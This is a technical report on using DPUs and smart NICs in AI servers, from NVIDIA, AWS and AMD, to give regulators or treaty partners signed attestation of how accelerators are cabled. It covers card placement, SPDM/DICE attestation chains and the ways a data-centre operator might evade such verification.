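# Smart NICs and DPUs as Per-Server Witnesses of How AI Accelerators Are Attached to the Network

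## AI servers, their networks and what a witness would have to state

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. It sits inside a server and handles network traffic, storage connections and some security functions separately from the server's main processors. Examples include NVIDIA's BlueField cards and the Nitro cards of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Cloud companies adopted such cards for efficiency and security. Researchers in AI governance have since identified network cards as one possible place for outside checks on AI computing. One possible check is a signed statement to a regulator or treaty partner describing how a server full of AI chips connects to the machines around it. No known product produces such statements for outsiders today.

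### An eight-GPU server and its connections

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), Google's TPU or AWS's Trainium. Large models need many of them at once. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates that storing Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, takes the memory of at least 13 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta trained it on more than 16,000. The chips also have to exchange results constantly. In tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing the work, several accelerators each compute part of one operation and must combine the parts before the next operation can start, so a slow link delays the whole group.

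NVIDIA's DGX Rubin NVL8, a current example of the servers that house these chips, holds eight GPUs and two ordinary Intel processors. Those processors and their operating system make up the host. Eight accelerators is also the usual number in other vendors' servers. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026), a paper on scheduling work in GPU clusters, traces this eight-accelerator layout to NVIDIA's early DGX-1 and notes that a vendor-neutral baseboard standard and servers with AMD, Intel and Huawei accelerators all follow it.

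Inside the chassis, the eight GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. This scale-up link has a total bandwidth of 28.8 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, and is entirely separate from the network cards. Scale-up links can also extend beyond the chassis. Xu and colleagues define a scale-up system by its bandwidth and delay, and allow it to span several racks.

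Data bound for GPUs in other servers leaves through the back-end network, also called the scale-out or east-west network. The server has eight ports for this network, each running at up to 800 gigabits per second. Their cables run to leaf switches, which connect directly to servers, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to one another. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes the cabling for groups of 72 servers. Within a group, GPUs in the same position in each server are one switch apart, while traffic between positions or between groups crosses a spine switch. An outsider can compare a statement about a server's connections with a specific cabling plan like this one.

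The front-end, or north-south, network links the server to storage, management software and users. In the same design, it is an Ethernet network that the server reaches through a BlueField-4 DPU. A third, much slower network connects the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators control the machine even when its operating system is down.

Working clusters show the same division. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster whose eight-GPU servers each have eight 400-gigabit ports for the GPUs, two more for storage and a low-speed management port. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports 800 gigabits per second of back-end bandwidth for each GPU and 200 on the front end in a 150-megawatt data centre. At both sites, the back-end network has four times the capacity of the front-end network, but the front-end links are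 still fast, and a verifier who looked only at the back end would miss them.

### Network cards with their own computers

A network interface card (NIC) connects a server to a network by moving packets between the server's memory and the cable. A data processing unit (DPU) does this too, but software on the card can also decide what happens to the packets. "Smart NIC" is a looser name for much the same thing, and *In-Network Memory Access* (2025) notes that vendors each have their own definition.

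The BlueField-3 is one such card. *XenoFlow* (2025), a study that ran a load balancer on one, describes 16 Arm cores running Linux beside specialised packet-processing hardware. Every packet passes through this hardware, and the Linux cores receive only the packets it forwards. Software on the card therefore has a privileged position on the link but does not automatically handle all the traffic on it.

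SuperNIC is NVIDIA's term for a NIC tuned for traffic between accelerators in different servers. NVIDIA's *What Is a SuperNIC?* recommends one for each GPU and says a SuperNIC needs less computing power than a DPU because it does not take over work from the host. The back-end ports of the DGX Rubin NVL8 belong to ConnectX-9 SuperNICs, so the DPU is on a different network from the accelerators' main traffic, at least in this server.

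Cloud providers had two reasons to move network control off the host. The first was to free the host's resources. In AWS's early servers, the main processors ran the management tools and the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) puts the resources lost to them at up to 30 percent. The second was to keep control of the network when a customer, or tenant, wants the whole machine with no hypervisor underneath, an arrangement known as bare metal. The tenant could delete any network rule enforced on such a host. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the Nitro cards are physically separate computers that mediate all access to the outside network, whether or not a hypervisor is running.

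That separation makes the card interesting as a witness, because a tenant can replace all the software on the host without replacing the software on the card. But the separation exists to protect the cloud company from its customers, and an outside verifier also has to worry about the cloud company.

### Attestation in one exchange

Attestation is a report of what a device is and what software it runs, signed with a key held in hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It separates the party that appraises the evidence from the party that acts on the result. In the simplest case, one outside verifier does both.

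Suppose a verifier wants to know whether a card runs approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The verifier already has the card's public key, obtained in some trustworthy way. The matching private key stays inside the card. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The verifier picks a large random number *n*, called a nonce, and sends it to the card.
2. When the card started, its first code computed a hash of the firmware, *m* = H(firmware). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes. This is the measurement.
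3. The card signs both values with its private key, *s* = Sign(*n*, *m*), and returns *m* and *s*.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, confirms that it covers the *n* just sent, and looks up *m* in a list of approved firmware.

Altered firmware produces the wrong *m*. A recording of an earlier reply contains the wrong *n*; a draft by IETF (2026) explains that a nonce lets the verifier determine that the evidence belongs to the current check. A different device cannot produce a valid *s* because it lacks the private key. These checks all depend on the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the key and the first code to run. If someone extracts the key or changes that code, the checks can still pass, but they prove nothing.

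The signature also does not show whether approved firmware has bugs or whether the information it receives from outside is true. The truth of that information matters a great deal for a report about a cable, but hardly at all for a report about the card's own software, since the card measures itself.

### The contents of an attachment statement

An attachment statement is a signed, dated record in which a card lists its own ports and the device connected to each. It would need the following fields.

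| Field | Content | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Card identity | A public key or certificate belonging to one physical card | One card could answer for many |
| Port | The card's port, with empty ports listed too | A second cable could go unreported |
| Neighbour's identity | The switch or other device at the far end, ideally with a key of its own | The verifier could not tell one switch from another |
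| Neighbour's port | The socket on that device | Two cards could report the same socket unnoticed |
| Link speed | The rate at which the link is running | A slow management link would look like a training link |
| Time | When the card recorded the connection | Old cabling could pass for current cabling |
| Nonce | The verifier's random number | The operator could replay an earlier statement |
| Signature | Made with the card's private key over all the fields above | Anyone could edit the statement |

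A complete statement, made in reply to a given nonce, might be that port 1 of card A was connected to port 17 of leaf switch L3 at 800 gigabits per second at 14:02 on a given day. The firmware measurement would have to accompany it, because altered firmware could put a valid signature on a false description of the cabling.

Some fields deserve more confidence than others. The card holds its own key, and its hardware registers the link speed, but it can learn the neighbour's name only from messages that arrive on the cable. Birkholz and colleagues describe something close to a report on layout, in which the lead module of a large router collects evidence from the other modules and reports how the whole device fits together. But those modules share an enclosure and each produces evidence about itself, whereas a server and a switch are separate machines, and the switch may produce no evidence.

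No field identifies an accelerator either. The verifier must establish separately that card A sits in a server with eight GPUs and that those GPUs send their traffic through card A.

A fresh nonce shows that the reply was made after the verifier's request, while the time identifies the moment the reply describes. A technician can still move a cable a minute later. IETF (2025) describes attestation in which the verifier requests evidence each time, and a streaming form that allows closer monitoring because the device keeps sending evidence to a subscriber.

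### Why a verifier would want to know

Rules on AI increasingly refer to the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, also set a threshold for networking. It included reporting duties for clusters that exceeded both 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking bandwidth.

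Suppose that accelerators could sign truthful records of their own work. A developer could still hand over the records of 10,000 chips and say nothing about another 10,000 that took part in the same training run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this selective reporting, and argue that measurements of training are complete only if the verifier also knows how the cluster was configured and which devices it included. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the wider task the name compute accounting: establishing that a declared data centre has no large undeclared uses. (Finding data centres that nobody declared is a separate job, and a card's statement offers little help with it.)

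O'Gara and colleagues consider possible sources of information about a cluster's configuration. Management software already contains detailed information and is the easiest source when the operator is friendly. They doubt that it would resist easy tampering, or that one method would suit the mix of suppliers and network layouts in real data centres. Individual devices might be harder to manipulate, but each has information about only a small part of the cluster. A host's processor can list its own network interfaces but has no information about the wider cluster, and NICs and switches receive information only about directly connected devices.

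This limitation matters most for the purpose O'Gara and colleagues discuss at that point, which is having equipment enforce a cap on the number of connected chips. To enforce a cap of 10,000, a device needs information about all the other connected chips. A witness only has to report its own cables correctly, and the verifier can assemble the reports elsewhere. But because each card's view is so narrow, it cannot reveal an omission by a neighbour two switches away, so the verifier needs statements from nearly every card.

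It is hard to say how close to complete the set of statements must be, because a few missing ones could hide an attack that O'Gara and colleagues describe. An operator could train a model on two supposedly separate clusters and use a few compromised devices to carry the averaged gradients, the numbers by which the model's parameters change at each step, between them. Better methods of decentralised training would make this easier, since they work over slower links. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic that leaves each accelerator and controlling who receives the keys, which would limit connections as well as reveal them. The H100 has encryption hardware for its connection to the host, but its NVLink ports would probably need hardware of their own.

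### Three adversaries

Whether a statement deserves belief depends on who might want it to be false, and on what that party can reach.

The weakest adversary is a tenant with full control of the host. This tenant can install any operating system and send the card any command the host's connection permits, but has no administrator account on the card and cannot enter the building. Cloud providers already design against such tenants.

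The operator is the organisation that runs the data centre. Through its administration tools, it can log in to the card, install software, change the network settings and decide which reports leave the site. Cloud companies treat their own staff as a risk. AWS, for example, presents the Nitro System as a design that rules out administrator access to a customer's running server. That promise protects the customer's data, but the same operator might still be able to influence what a card reports to a regulator.

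The strongest adversary is an operator who also tampers with hardware, by opening cards, extracting keys or inserting equipment into a cable. The seriousness of this threat depends on the setting. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a cloud provider might serve as a trusted intermediary under domestic rules, whereas a treaty may have no party that every side trusts in that role. If the operator is a suspect state, the verifier has to assume that people with time and money will physically attack the hardware.

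Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, modelled on international nuclear inspections, under which interference may be possible as long as it leaves traces. Petrie and Aarne accept this standard for verification, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. That condition may be too weak for a map of connections, since only a few cards need to report falsely to hide a bridge between two clusters.

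The value of a card's statement against each of these adversaries depends on facts about the hardware. A verifier needs to know which of the server's links the card carries or controls, which connections between accelerators bypass it, and whether it can prove its identity and firmware to someone who does not trust its owner. The verifier also needs to know how the card receives its neighbour's name, whether another device could supply a false one, and what the host or an administrator can change without leaving a trace in the signed report. It also matters how much of a cluster a verifier can reconstruct from many such statements when some are missing or false, and whether the card's traffic measurements can expose an undeclared link.

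## Which network links of a server the card carries or controls

A DPU carries a link when the link's packets pass through it. It controls a link when a different card moves the packets but the DPU sets that card's rules and reads its measurements. In many of NVIDIA's servers, the DPU neither carries nor controls the back-end links, because the accelerators' traffic leaves through separate NVIDIA ConnectX cards. AWS's Nitro cards do carry this traffic. BlueField Astra, a feature NVIDIA announced in January 2026, gives a DPU control of the back-end cards in one of NVIDIA's newest systems.

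### From a GPU to the first switch

The DGX B200 is NVIDIA's own eight-GPU server. Other manufacturers build similar machines around HGX, the GPU baseboard NVIDIA sells them, and may fit different network cards.

A DGX B200 has eight single-port ConnectX-7 cards for the back-end network, one for each GPU. When GPU 0 needs to send a result to a GPU in another server, software on the host sets up the transfer. GPU 0's card can then read the data directly from GPU 0's memory over PCIe, the bus that connects cards inside a server. The card divides the data into packets and sends them along an internal cable to a socket on the back of the chassis. On NVIDIA's port map, GPU 0 has the second port of the fourth socket. An external cable carries the packets from that port to a leaf switch.

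The server also contains two BlueField-3 DPUs, but the packet passes through neither. Each DPU has two ports of up to 400 gigabits per second, which serve storage and management. The eight ConnectX-7 ports also run at up to 400 gigabits per second each, so 3,200 gigabits per second of back-end capacity bypasses the DPUs.

The eight back-end ports share four sockets, so a statement has to list ports and not just sockets. A full list would also include the 1-gigabit port for the server's BMC, the 10-gigabit port on the main board and the two 100-gigabit ports on an optional further card. That card gives the host a route out of the server that involves neither a ConnectX-7 nor a BlueField, so the verifier would not learn of that route even if every ConnectX and BlueField in the machine reported its connections accurately.

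An operator may install a BlueField without using its processor. NVIDIA's *Core Components*, part of a cluster design for the DGX B200, puts the BlueField-3 cards in NIC mode, in which they behave like ordinary network adapters. The operator must take the card out of this mode before software on the card's own processor can write the attachment statement.

The newer DGX B300 divides its network links the same way. Eight 800-gigabit-per-second ConnectX-8 cards, each with its own socket, connect it to the back end, and two BlueField-3 cards carry storage and management traffic.

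### Compute trays in a 72-GPU rack

The DGX GB200 is a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays. Each tray is in effect a server, with four GPUs, two CPUs and its own operating system. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists four single-port ConnectX-7 cards per tray for the cluster network and two dual-port BlueField-3 cards for storage and management.

NVIDIA's *Networking* places the ConnectX-7 ports on the back-end network between racks, which uses InfiniBand, an alternative to Ethernet for large computing clusters. It places one port of each BlueField-3 on the Ethernet storage network and the other on the Ethernet network for setting up and managing the trays. The rack has 72 ConnectX-7 ports and 72 BlueField-3 ports, so DPUs hold half of the fast ports but none of those on the normal route between GPUs in different racks.

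That route depends on cabling and settings as well as the type of card. An operator can switch a BlueField-3 port to InfiniBand and could then plug it into the back-end network. A verifier who knows only that a port belongs to a BlueField therefore cannot assume it leads to storage.

The GB300 generation has fewer DPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists four ConnectX-8 SuperNICs and one BlueField-3 per tray. This BlueField model has two 400-gigabit ports, but NVIDIA's *Networking Hardware* puts its total capacity at about 480 gigabits per second. Reporting only the speed of each link would therefore imply a capacity of 800 gigabits per second, which is too high.

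The operator of a GB200 rack could give a verifier honest statements from all 36 BlueField-3 cards without revealing anything about which other racks the rack's GPUs exchange data with over the normal back-end network. The BlueField statements would cover only the front-end links, so that information would have to come from the ConnectX cards.

### BlueField Astra

NVIDIA's Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture, or Astra, brings back-end links under a DPU by having one BlueField-4 manage all the SuperNICs in a tray. NVIDIA introduced it for the Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB200 and GB300 racks. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip-design conference, relays NVIDIA's estimate that giving every back-end card its own processor, memory and management connection instead would take four times as much power.

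Astra is meant for bare-metal servers. In earlier designs, software on the host, which the tenant controls, configured the back-end cards. According to NVIDIA, Astra changes this as follows:

1. Each ConnectX-9 SuperNIC has a dedicated connection to the BlueField-4, which does not depend on the host's processors. ServeTheHome's reporter inferred from the talk and a demonstration that these connections use PCIe.
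2. The software that configures the SuperNICs moves from the host to the BlueField-4. The tenant can no longer view or change the settings.
3. The cloud company sends its rules to the BlueField-4 through a separate management port, and the BlueField-4 writes them into the SuperNICs. One rule might allow a tray to exchange packets only with other trays that the same tenant rents.
4. The tenant's GPUs send their data through the SuperNICs, whose hardware applies the rules to the packets.
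5. The BlueField-4 collects measurements from the SuperNICs.

In its announcement, NVIDIA writes that "the DPU controls all network I/O to and from the compute node." This is defensible if "controls" is not taken to mean "carries". In a later description of the same tray, NVIDIA divides the tray's 7.2 terabits per second of network bandwidth into 0.8 on the BlueField-4's own front-end path and 1.6 on each of four back-end paths, so only about 11 percent of the capacity runs through the DPU. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage because the back-end traffic is not limited by an 800-gigabit interface.

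Other descriptions make this difference less clear. At the conference, NVIDIA described the DPU as owning the data path, but ServeTheHome's report explains that the added connections are for management and let NVIDIA avoid putting a BlueField-4 on every ConnectX-9 link. WWT, a technology reseller that works with NVIDIA, wrongly says that all Ethernet traffic between racks crosses a BlueField-4. A single 1.6-terabit back-end path has twice the capacity of the card's network interface, so the card could not carry all of that traffic.

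The DPUs do not carry all of the rack's traffic. The host's BMC has a separate management port, and the GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, which does not pass through any DPU.

### What control adds for a witness

NVIDIA demonstrated a BlueField-4 monitoring all the ConnectX-9 cards in a tray and their traffic. Software on the BlueField-4 could plausibly use the same connections to collect the state of every back-end port and put it into one attachment statement. NVIDIA describes using the connections for provisioning, enforcing rules and monitoring, but does not mention statements to an outside verifier.

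The card's processor can play a similar role on links the card carries and links it only controls. On the BlueField-4's own front-end link, the processor can set the rules and leave the packets to the card's built-in ConnectX-9 hardware. Astra extends this division of labour to SuperNICs elsewhere in the tray.

The verifier has to trust more devices for a back-end link than for the front-end link. The front-end port and the processor that describes it are on the same card. For a back-end link, the BlueField-4 would be signing information it had received from a SuperNIC, so the verifier would also need evidence about the SuperNIC's firmware.

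Another advantage of a card that carries a link is that the operator cannot remove it or turn it off without losing the link. NVIDIA does not explain what happens to back-end traffic under Astra when the BlueField-4 stops. If the SuperNICs continue to work under the last rules they received, an operator could switch off the BlueField-4 and keep the network running. The verifier would then have to treat a missing statement as a warning.

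### Counting the back-end links of a Vera Rubin tray

A verifier also needs to know how many links to expect, and NVIDIA's figures differ on this. NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72* lists 144 single-port ConnectX-9 cards per rack at 800 gigabits per second, or eight in each of the 18 trays. WWT counts four per tray, and NVIDIA's bandwidth breakdown shows four back-end paths. Both versions total 6.4 terabits per second per tray, so they disagree on how the capacity is split between cards. Someone checking for a missing port would need the parts list for the exact model.

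The number of cables or fibres to follow can be even larger. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Multiplane Network Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes a layout that splits a 1.6-terabit connection into eight links of 200 gigabits per second, each to a different switch. NVIDIA developed it to connect up to 512,000 GPUs. A tray with four such connections would have 32 back-end links, and a rack of 18 trays would have 576. A GPU's traffic would then have no single "first switch", and a statement that named one switch per connection would leave out seven-eighths of the capacity.

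### Where Astra applies

NVIDIA's accounts of Astra concern Ethernet. In the announcement, NVIDIA discusses its Ethernet SuperNICs, and in a later post it ties the feature to Spectrum-X, its line of Ethernet products for AI clusters. But the ConnectX-9 also supports InfiniBand, and NVIDIA's plans for Rubin clusters include both kinds of network.

WWT states that InfiniBand back-end traffic runs through the ConnectX-9 cards and does not cross the BlueField-4. It is unclear whether the BlueField-4 can still control those cards. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, which covers clusters of the DGX Rubin NVL8, assigns management of the InfiniBand network to separate appliances. WWT mentions BlueField software that gathers some information about InfiniBand traffic by reading the memory of the host's operating system, but a tenant who controls that operating system might be able to falsify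 that information. Without better documentation, a verifier should not assume that a BlueField-4 can report independently on InfiniBand ports.

Astra is also available only in "select NVIDIA Rubin platforms" with ConnectX-9 cards, according to NVIDIA's BlueField-4 datasheet, so buying a BlueField-4 is not enough to get it. The DGX Rubin NVL8 has both types of card, but its cluster design connects the ConnectX-9 cards to InfiniBand. That design also does not currently support multiple tenants, so the main reason for having Astra does not apply. Both cards use the same NVIDIA software framework, DOCA, but this does not show that one card controls the other.

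The feature is new even on the Vera Rubin NVL72. James wrote in *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* that Vera Rubin products were scheduled to ship in the second half of 2026. The GB200 and GB300 racks already in data centres have BlueField-3 cards and use the older arrangement.

### AWS: the same card type on both networks

AWS offers its customers two main network adapters. The Elastic Network Adapter (ENA) handles ordinary traffic, and the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA) connects accelerators in different servers. Two AWS documents together show that Nitro cards carry the EFA traffic. *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* describes EFA as part of the Nitro System, and AWS states in its description of the system's components that the Nitro cards provide all of a server's input and output interfaces, including networking.

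AWS advertises that EFA lets GPUs in different servers communicate with "operating system bypass". The traffic bypasses only the host's operating system, not the Nitro card. As in the DGX B200, data can move between GPU memory and the network adapter without the host copying it, but it still has to go through the adapter to reach the cable.

The contrast with NVIDIA's own design is clearest for the GB200, which both companies use. AWS sends all of the GPUs' network traffic through a DPU, while NVIDIA's design sends it through ConnectX-7 cards without involving a DPU. AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists 28.8 terabits per second of EFA networking for a 72-GPU GB200 system, or 400 gigabits per second for each GPU. The four ConnectX-7 cards in NVIDIA's GB200 tray provide the same bandwidth per GPU.

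The number of Nitro cards in a server is harder to establish because AWS says only that a system has one or more. In an example in its setup instructions for the P5, an eight-GPU server, AWS assigns each of 32 EFA devices to a numbered "network card", and the single ENA device can share the first number with an EFA device. Front-end and back-end traffic may therefore share a card in this configuration. The newer P6-B300 has separate bandwidth allowances: 6.4 terabits per second for EFA and 300 gigabits per second for ENA, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025).

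Bandwidth limits give another estimate of the number of cards. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists the Trn2, a server with AWS's Trainium2 accelerators, under the fifth version of Nitro. AWS limits that version to 200 gigabits per second per network card. A Trn2 server has 3.2 terabits per second of EFA networking, so it needs at least 16 network cards. However, these are the cards that AWS presents to a tenant, and they may not correspond one to one with the physical boards, which are what a verifier needs to count.

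AWS can already gather information from several cards without involving the host. One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others, and a private network inside the server connects them. The controller's role resembles the BlueField-4's under Astra, except that the cards it manages use the same main chip and base firmware design as the controller. A verifier might therefore have fewer designs to examine than in a Vera Rubin tray.

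This is the best card placement for a witness among the products considered, but the operator in this case also designs the cards and writes their firmware.

### AMD's separate DPU and AI NIC

AMD divides front-end and back-end traffic between cards much as NVIDIA's older servers do. According to AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026), the Pensando Salina DPU serves the front-end network, where it handles security and storage access. A separate card, the Pensando Vulcano 800 AI NIC, carries back-end traffic in Helios, AMD's rack of 72 GPUs. The Pensando Pollara 400 carries back-end traffic in existing clusters.

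Helios provides up to 2.4 terabits per second of back-end bandwidth for each GPU, or about 173 terabits per second for the rack, and none of it depends on the Salina. AMD puts all its networking under one software platform but does not describe a direct connection, like Astra's, through which the Salina would configure the Vulcano AI NICs. The Vulcano NICs are themselves programmable, and software updates can change how they handle packets. They are the obvious candidates to report on Helios's back-end links, if they also have the protected keys and boot process that attestation requires.

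The table shows how the DPU relates to the back-end links in each product. "Neither" means that, in the vendor's published design, the DPU does not carry or control those links.

| Product | Cards on the back-end links | DPU | Back-end links carried, controlled or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX B200 | 8 ConnectX-7 | 2 BlueField-3 | Neither |
| DGX B300 | 8 ConnectX-8 | 2 BlueField-3 | Neither |
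| DGX GB200, per tray | 4 ConnectX-7 | 2 BlueField-3 | Neither |
| GB300 NVL72, per tray | 4 ConnectX-8 | 1 BlueField-3 | Neither |
| DGX Rubin NVL8 | ConnectX-9, 8 ports | BlueField-4 | Neither |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 with Astra, Ethernet | ConnectX-9, 6.4 terabits per second per tray | 1 BlueField-4 per tray | Controlled |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, InfiniBand | ConnectX-9, 6.4 terabits per second per tray | 1 BlueField-4 per tray | Not carried; control unconfirmed |
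| AWS accelerator servers with EFA | Nitro cards | The same Nitro cards | Carried |
| AMD Helios | Vulcano 800 AI NICs | Salina | Neither |

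## How the card proves its identity and firmware

A BlueField-3 can already give an outsider signed evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA card running particular firmware. That evidence does not cover the device at the far end of any cable, and it very probably does not cover the operating system on the card's Arm cores, where a program that writes attachment statements would run. AWS signs evidence about its customers' software, but that evidence does not cover the network card's firmware or its cables.

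### The key in the chip and the certificate chain

NVIDIA burns a hash of its public signing key into fuses on the BlueField chip. When the card starts, it checks its firmware against that key. NVIDIA says nobody can interrupt or bypass this check while the card runs.

This keeps foreign firmware out, but it produces nothing that a verifier could examine from a distance. For that, the card uses DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. In DICE, each stage of the start-up process combines its own secret, *c*, with a hash of the next stage's code:

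*c*<sub>next</sub> = F(*c*, H(code of the next stage))

F is a one-way function, so the later stage cannot compute the earlier secret from the new one. The new secret yields a new key pair, and the earlier stage signs a certificate containing the new public key and the hash of the code. Altered code therefore gets a different key and a certificate with a different hash, which reveals the alteration.

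The BlueField-3 has a chain of six certificates, which NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* labels L1 to L6. The first three come with the card's software image. NVIDIA installs L4 in write-protected memory during production. The chip generates L5 and L6 each time it starts and keeps them in volatile memory. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The card signs its measurements with the private key belonging to L6.

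L4 is the natural choice for identifying the card in an attachment statement because it does not depend on the current firmware. A verifier who recorded L4 when the card was installed could recognise the same card after later firmware updates.

### The SPDM exchange through Redfish

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard set of messages for checking the identity and firmware of a component inside a machine. Redfish is a standard web interface for managing servers. A BlueField has a BMC separate from the server's. This BMC receives requests through Redfish and relays them to the card's security hardware as SPDM messages.

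There are two attestation targets, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*. One is the internal root of trust, a security processor in the BlueField chip called the Platform Security Controller (PSC), which holds measurements of the NIC and Arm components. The other is an external root of trust (ERoT), which holds measurements of the card's BMC. A full check queries each target as follows:

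1. The verifier requests the list of targets and picks one.
2. The verifier downloads that target's certificate chain and checks each signature up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier must have obtained the root certificate from NVIDIA and not from the operator.
3. The verifier sends a fresh 32-byte nonce and, optionally, a list of the measurements wanted. Without a list, the card returns all of them.
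4. The BMC replies with a task number, and the verifier polls the task until it is complete.
5. The verifier downloads the signed measurements, checks the signature against the last certificate in the chain and confirms that it covers the nonce.

The BMC cannot forge the internal root of trust's reply because it does not have the L6 private key, but it does control access. NVIDIA's example commands log in to the BMC as root, so an outside verifier would need either an account from the operator or to send the operator the nonce and wait for the reply.

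An operator who relays the request cannot change the card's reply, but can send the request to a different card. For example, a genuine BlueField-3 on a test bench would return a valid reply. The verifier therefore needs a separate record, perhaps from a physical inspection, of which L4 certificate belongs in which server.

The chain also makes NVIDIA the party that vouches for the card. NVIDIA lets customers install their own certificate chains in additional slots on a BlueField-3, but the Redfish interface supports only slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's chain. A verifier who wanted to use their own certificate would need a way to reach the card other than Redfish.

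### What the signed measurements contain

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 entries for the internal root of trust. The last column shows whether NVIDIA publishes an expected value.

| Entry | Content | Published reference value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version number of the measurement list | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of the PSC firmware | Yes |
| 3 | Hash of the NIC firmware | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of the Arm firmware | Yes |
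| 5 and 6 | Hashes of the NIC and Arm rollback counters | No |
| 7 and 8 | Hashes of the NIC and Arm security configurations | No |
| 9 and 10 | Hashes of the security configurations for the PSC's first replaceable code and its runtime firmware | No |
| 11 | Vendor and model identifiers | Yes |

Rollback counters stop someone from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. Only the certificates can distinguish two cards of the same model, because entry 11 contains the identifiers that a computer uses to recognise a type of card.

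The ERoT covers the BMC. NVIDIA's *SPDM Reference Measurements* describes a switch tray in which each ERoT measures both itself and the component it protects. The BlueField's ERoT probably works the same way. Its evidence helps a verifier check for tampering with the card's management software, but gives no information about the network ports.

The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a draft IETF format for the list of approved values that a verifier consults. These values can come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners (Fossati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest*). Here they come from NVIDIA, which publishes CoRIM files through an online service.

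Each file contains one or more records called CoMIDs, which give the expected values for a component. For the BlueField-3, one CoMID covers the NIC firmware and another covers the PSC and Arm firmware. The verifier checks NVIDIA's signature on the file, extracts the CoMIDs and compares their values with the card's.

In its switch-tray instructions, NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore any measurement that has no reference value. Following that advice for the BlueField-3 would leave entries 5 to 10 unchecked, including every hash of a security configuration. A company looking for accidental changes might accept this. A treaty verifier could do better by recording the values during an inspection and asking the operator to explain later changes.

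### Which NVIDIA devices can give this evidence

NVIDIA first released its attestation document in August 2023 and has since extended it to more devices. The *Document Revision History* dates the addition of BlueField-3 to January 2025. The latest version, 6.0, came after a March 2026 revision. In that version, *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, the BlueField-3, the ERoT and the chip in sixth-generation NVLink switches.

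BlueField-4 is not on the list. Its NVIDIA datasheet includes secure boot and device attestation using SPDM 1.1 and 1.2, so the card can presumably answer similar requests. But the attestation document has no measurement table for it, and NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* names only the three ConnectX generations and BlueField-3 as devices with published reference values. A verifier would need both the table and the reference values for BlueField-4, the card that controls the back-end ports under Astra.

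The situation is better for the SuperNICs that carry those links. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* includes hashes of the firmware and of the settings chosen by NVIDIA and the server manufacturer. It also covers debug tokens, which unlock diagnostic functions or special firmware. NVIDIA's reference value has every debug bit clear, so a card's measurements won't match it if someone has applied a token since the card last restarted. In a Vera Rubin tray, a verifier could check each SuperNIC's firmware without relying on the BlueField-4 to report it.

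The ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 tables and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* have no entry for a port's link speed or its neighbour. Even valid signatures from every card in a server would therefore not show how the cards are cabled.

### The Arm operating system

Software on the BlueField-3's Arm cores could collect the missing information, but the verifier would then need to know what that software is. NVIDIA calls entry 4 "ARM firmware" without specifying which boot stages that includes. A boot log in NVIDIA's *OP-TEE/fTPM* shows the PSC starting first, then two stages of Arm firmware, then UEFI (the firmware that loads an operating system), and then Linux.

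The hash in entry 4 almost certainly covers only code that loads before Linux. NVIDIA publishes a reference value for this entry, but owners can install their own Linux systems, and NVIDIA could not publish an expected hash for each one. No separate entry covers the Linux kernel or the programs that run on it.

UEFI Secure Boot, which NVIDIA turns on by default, checks the digital signatures on the boot loader and other important operating system files, and blocks unsigned code. But it does not give a remote verifier a record of the code it accepted.

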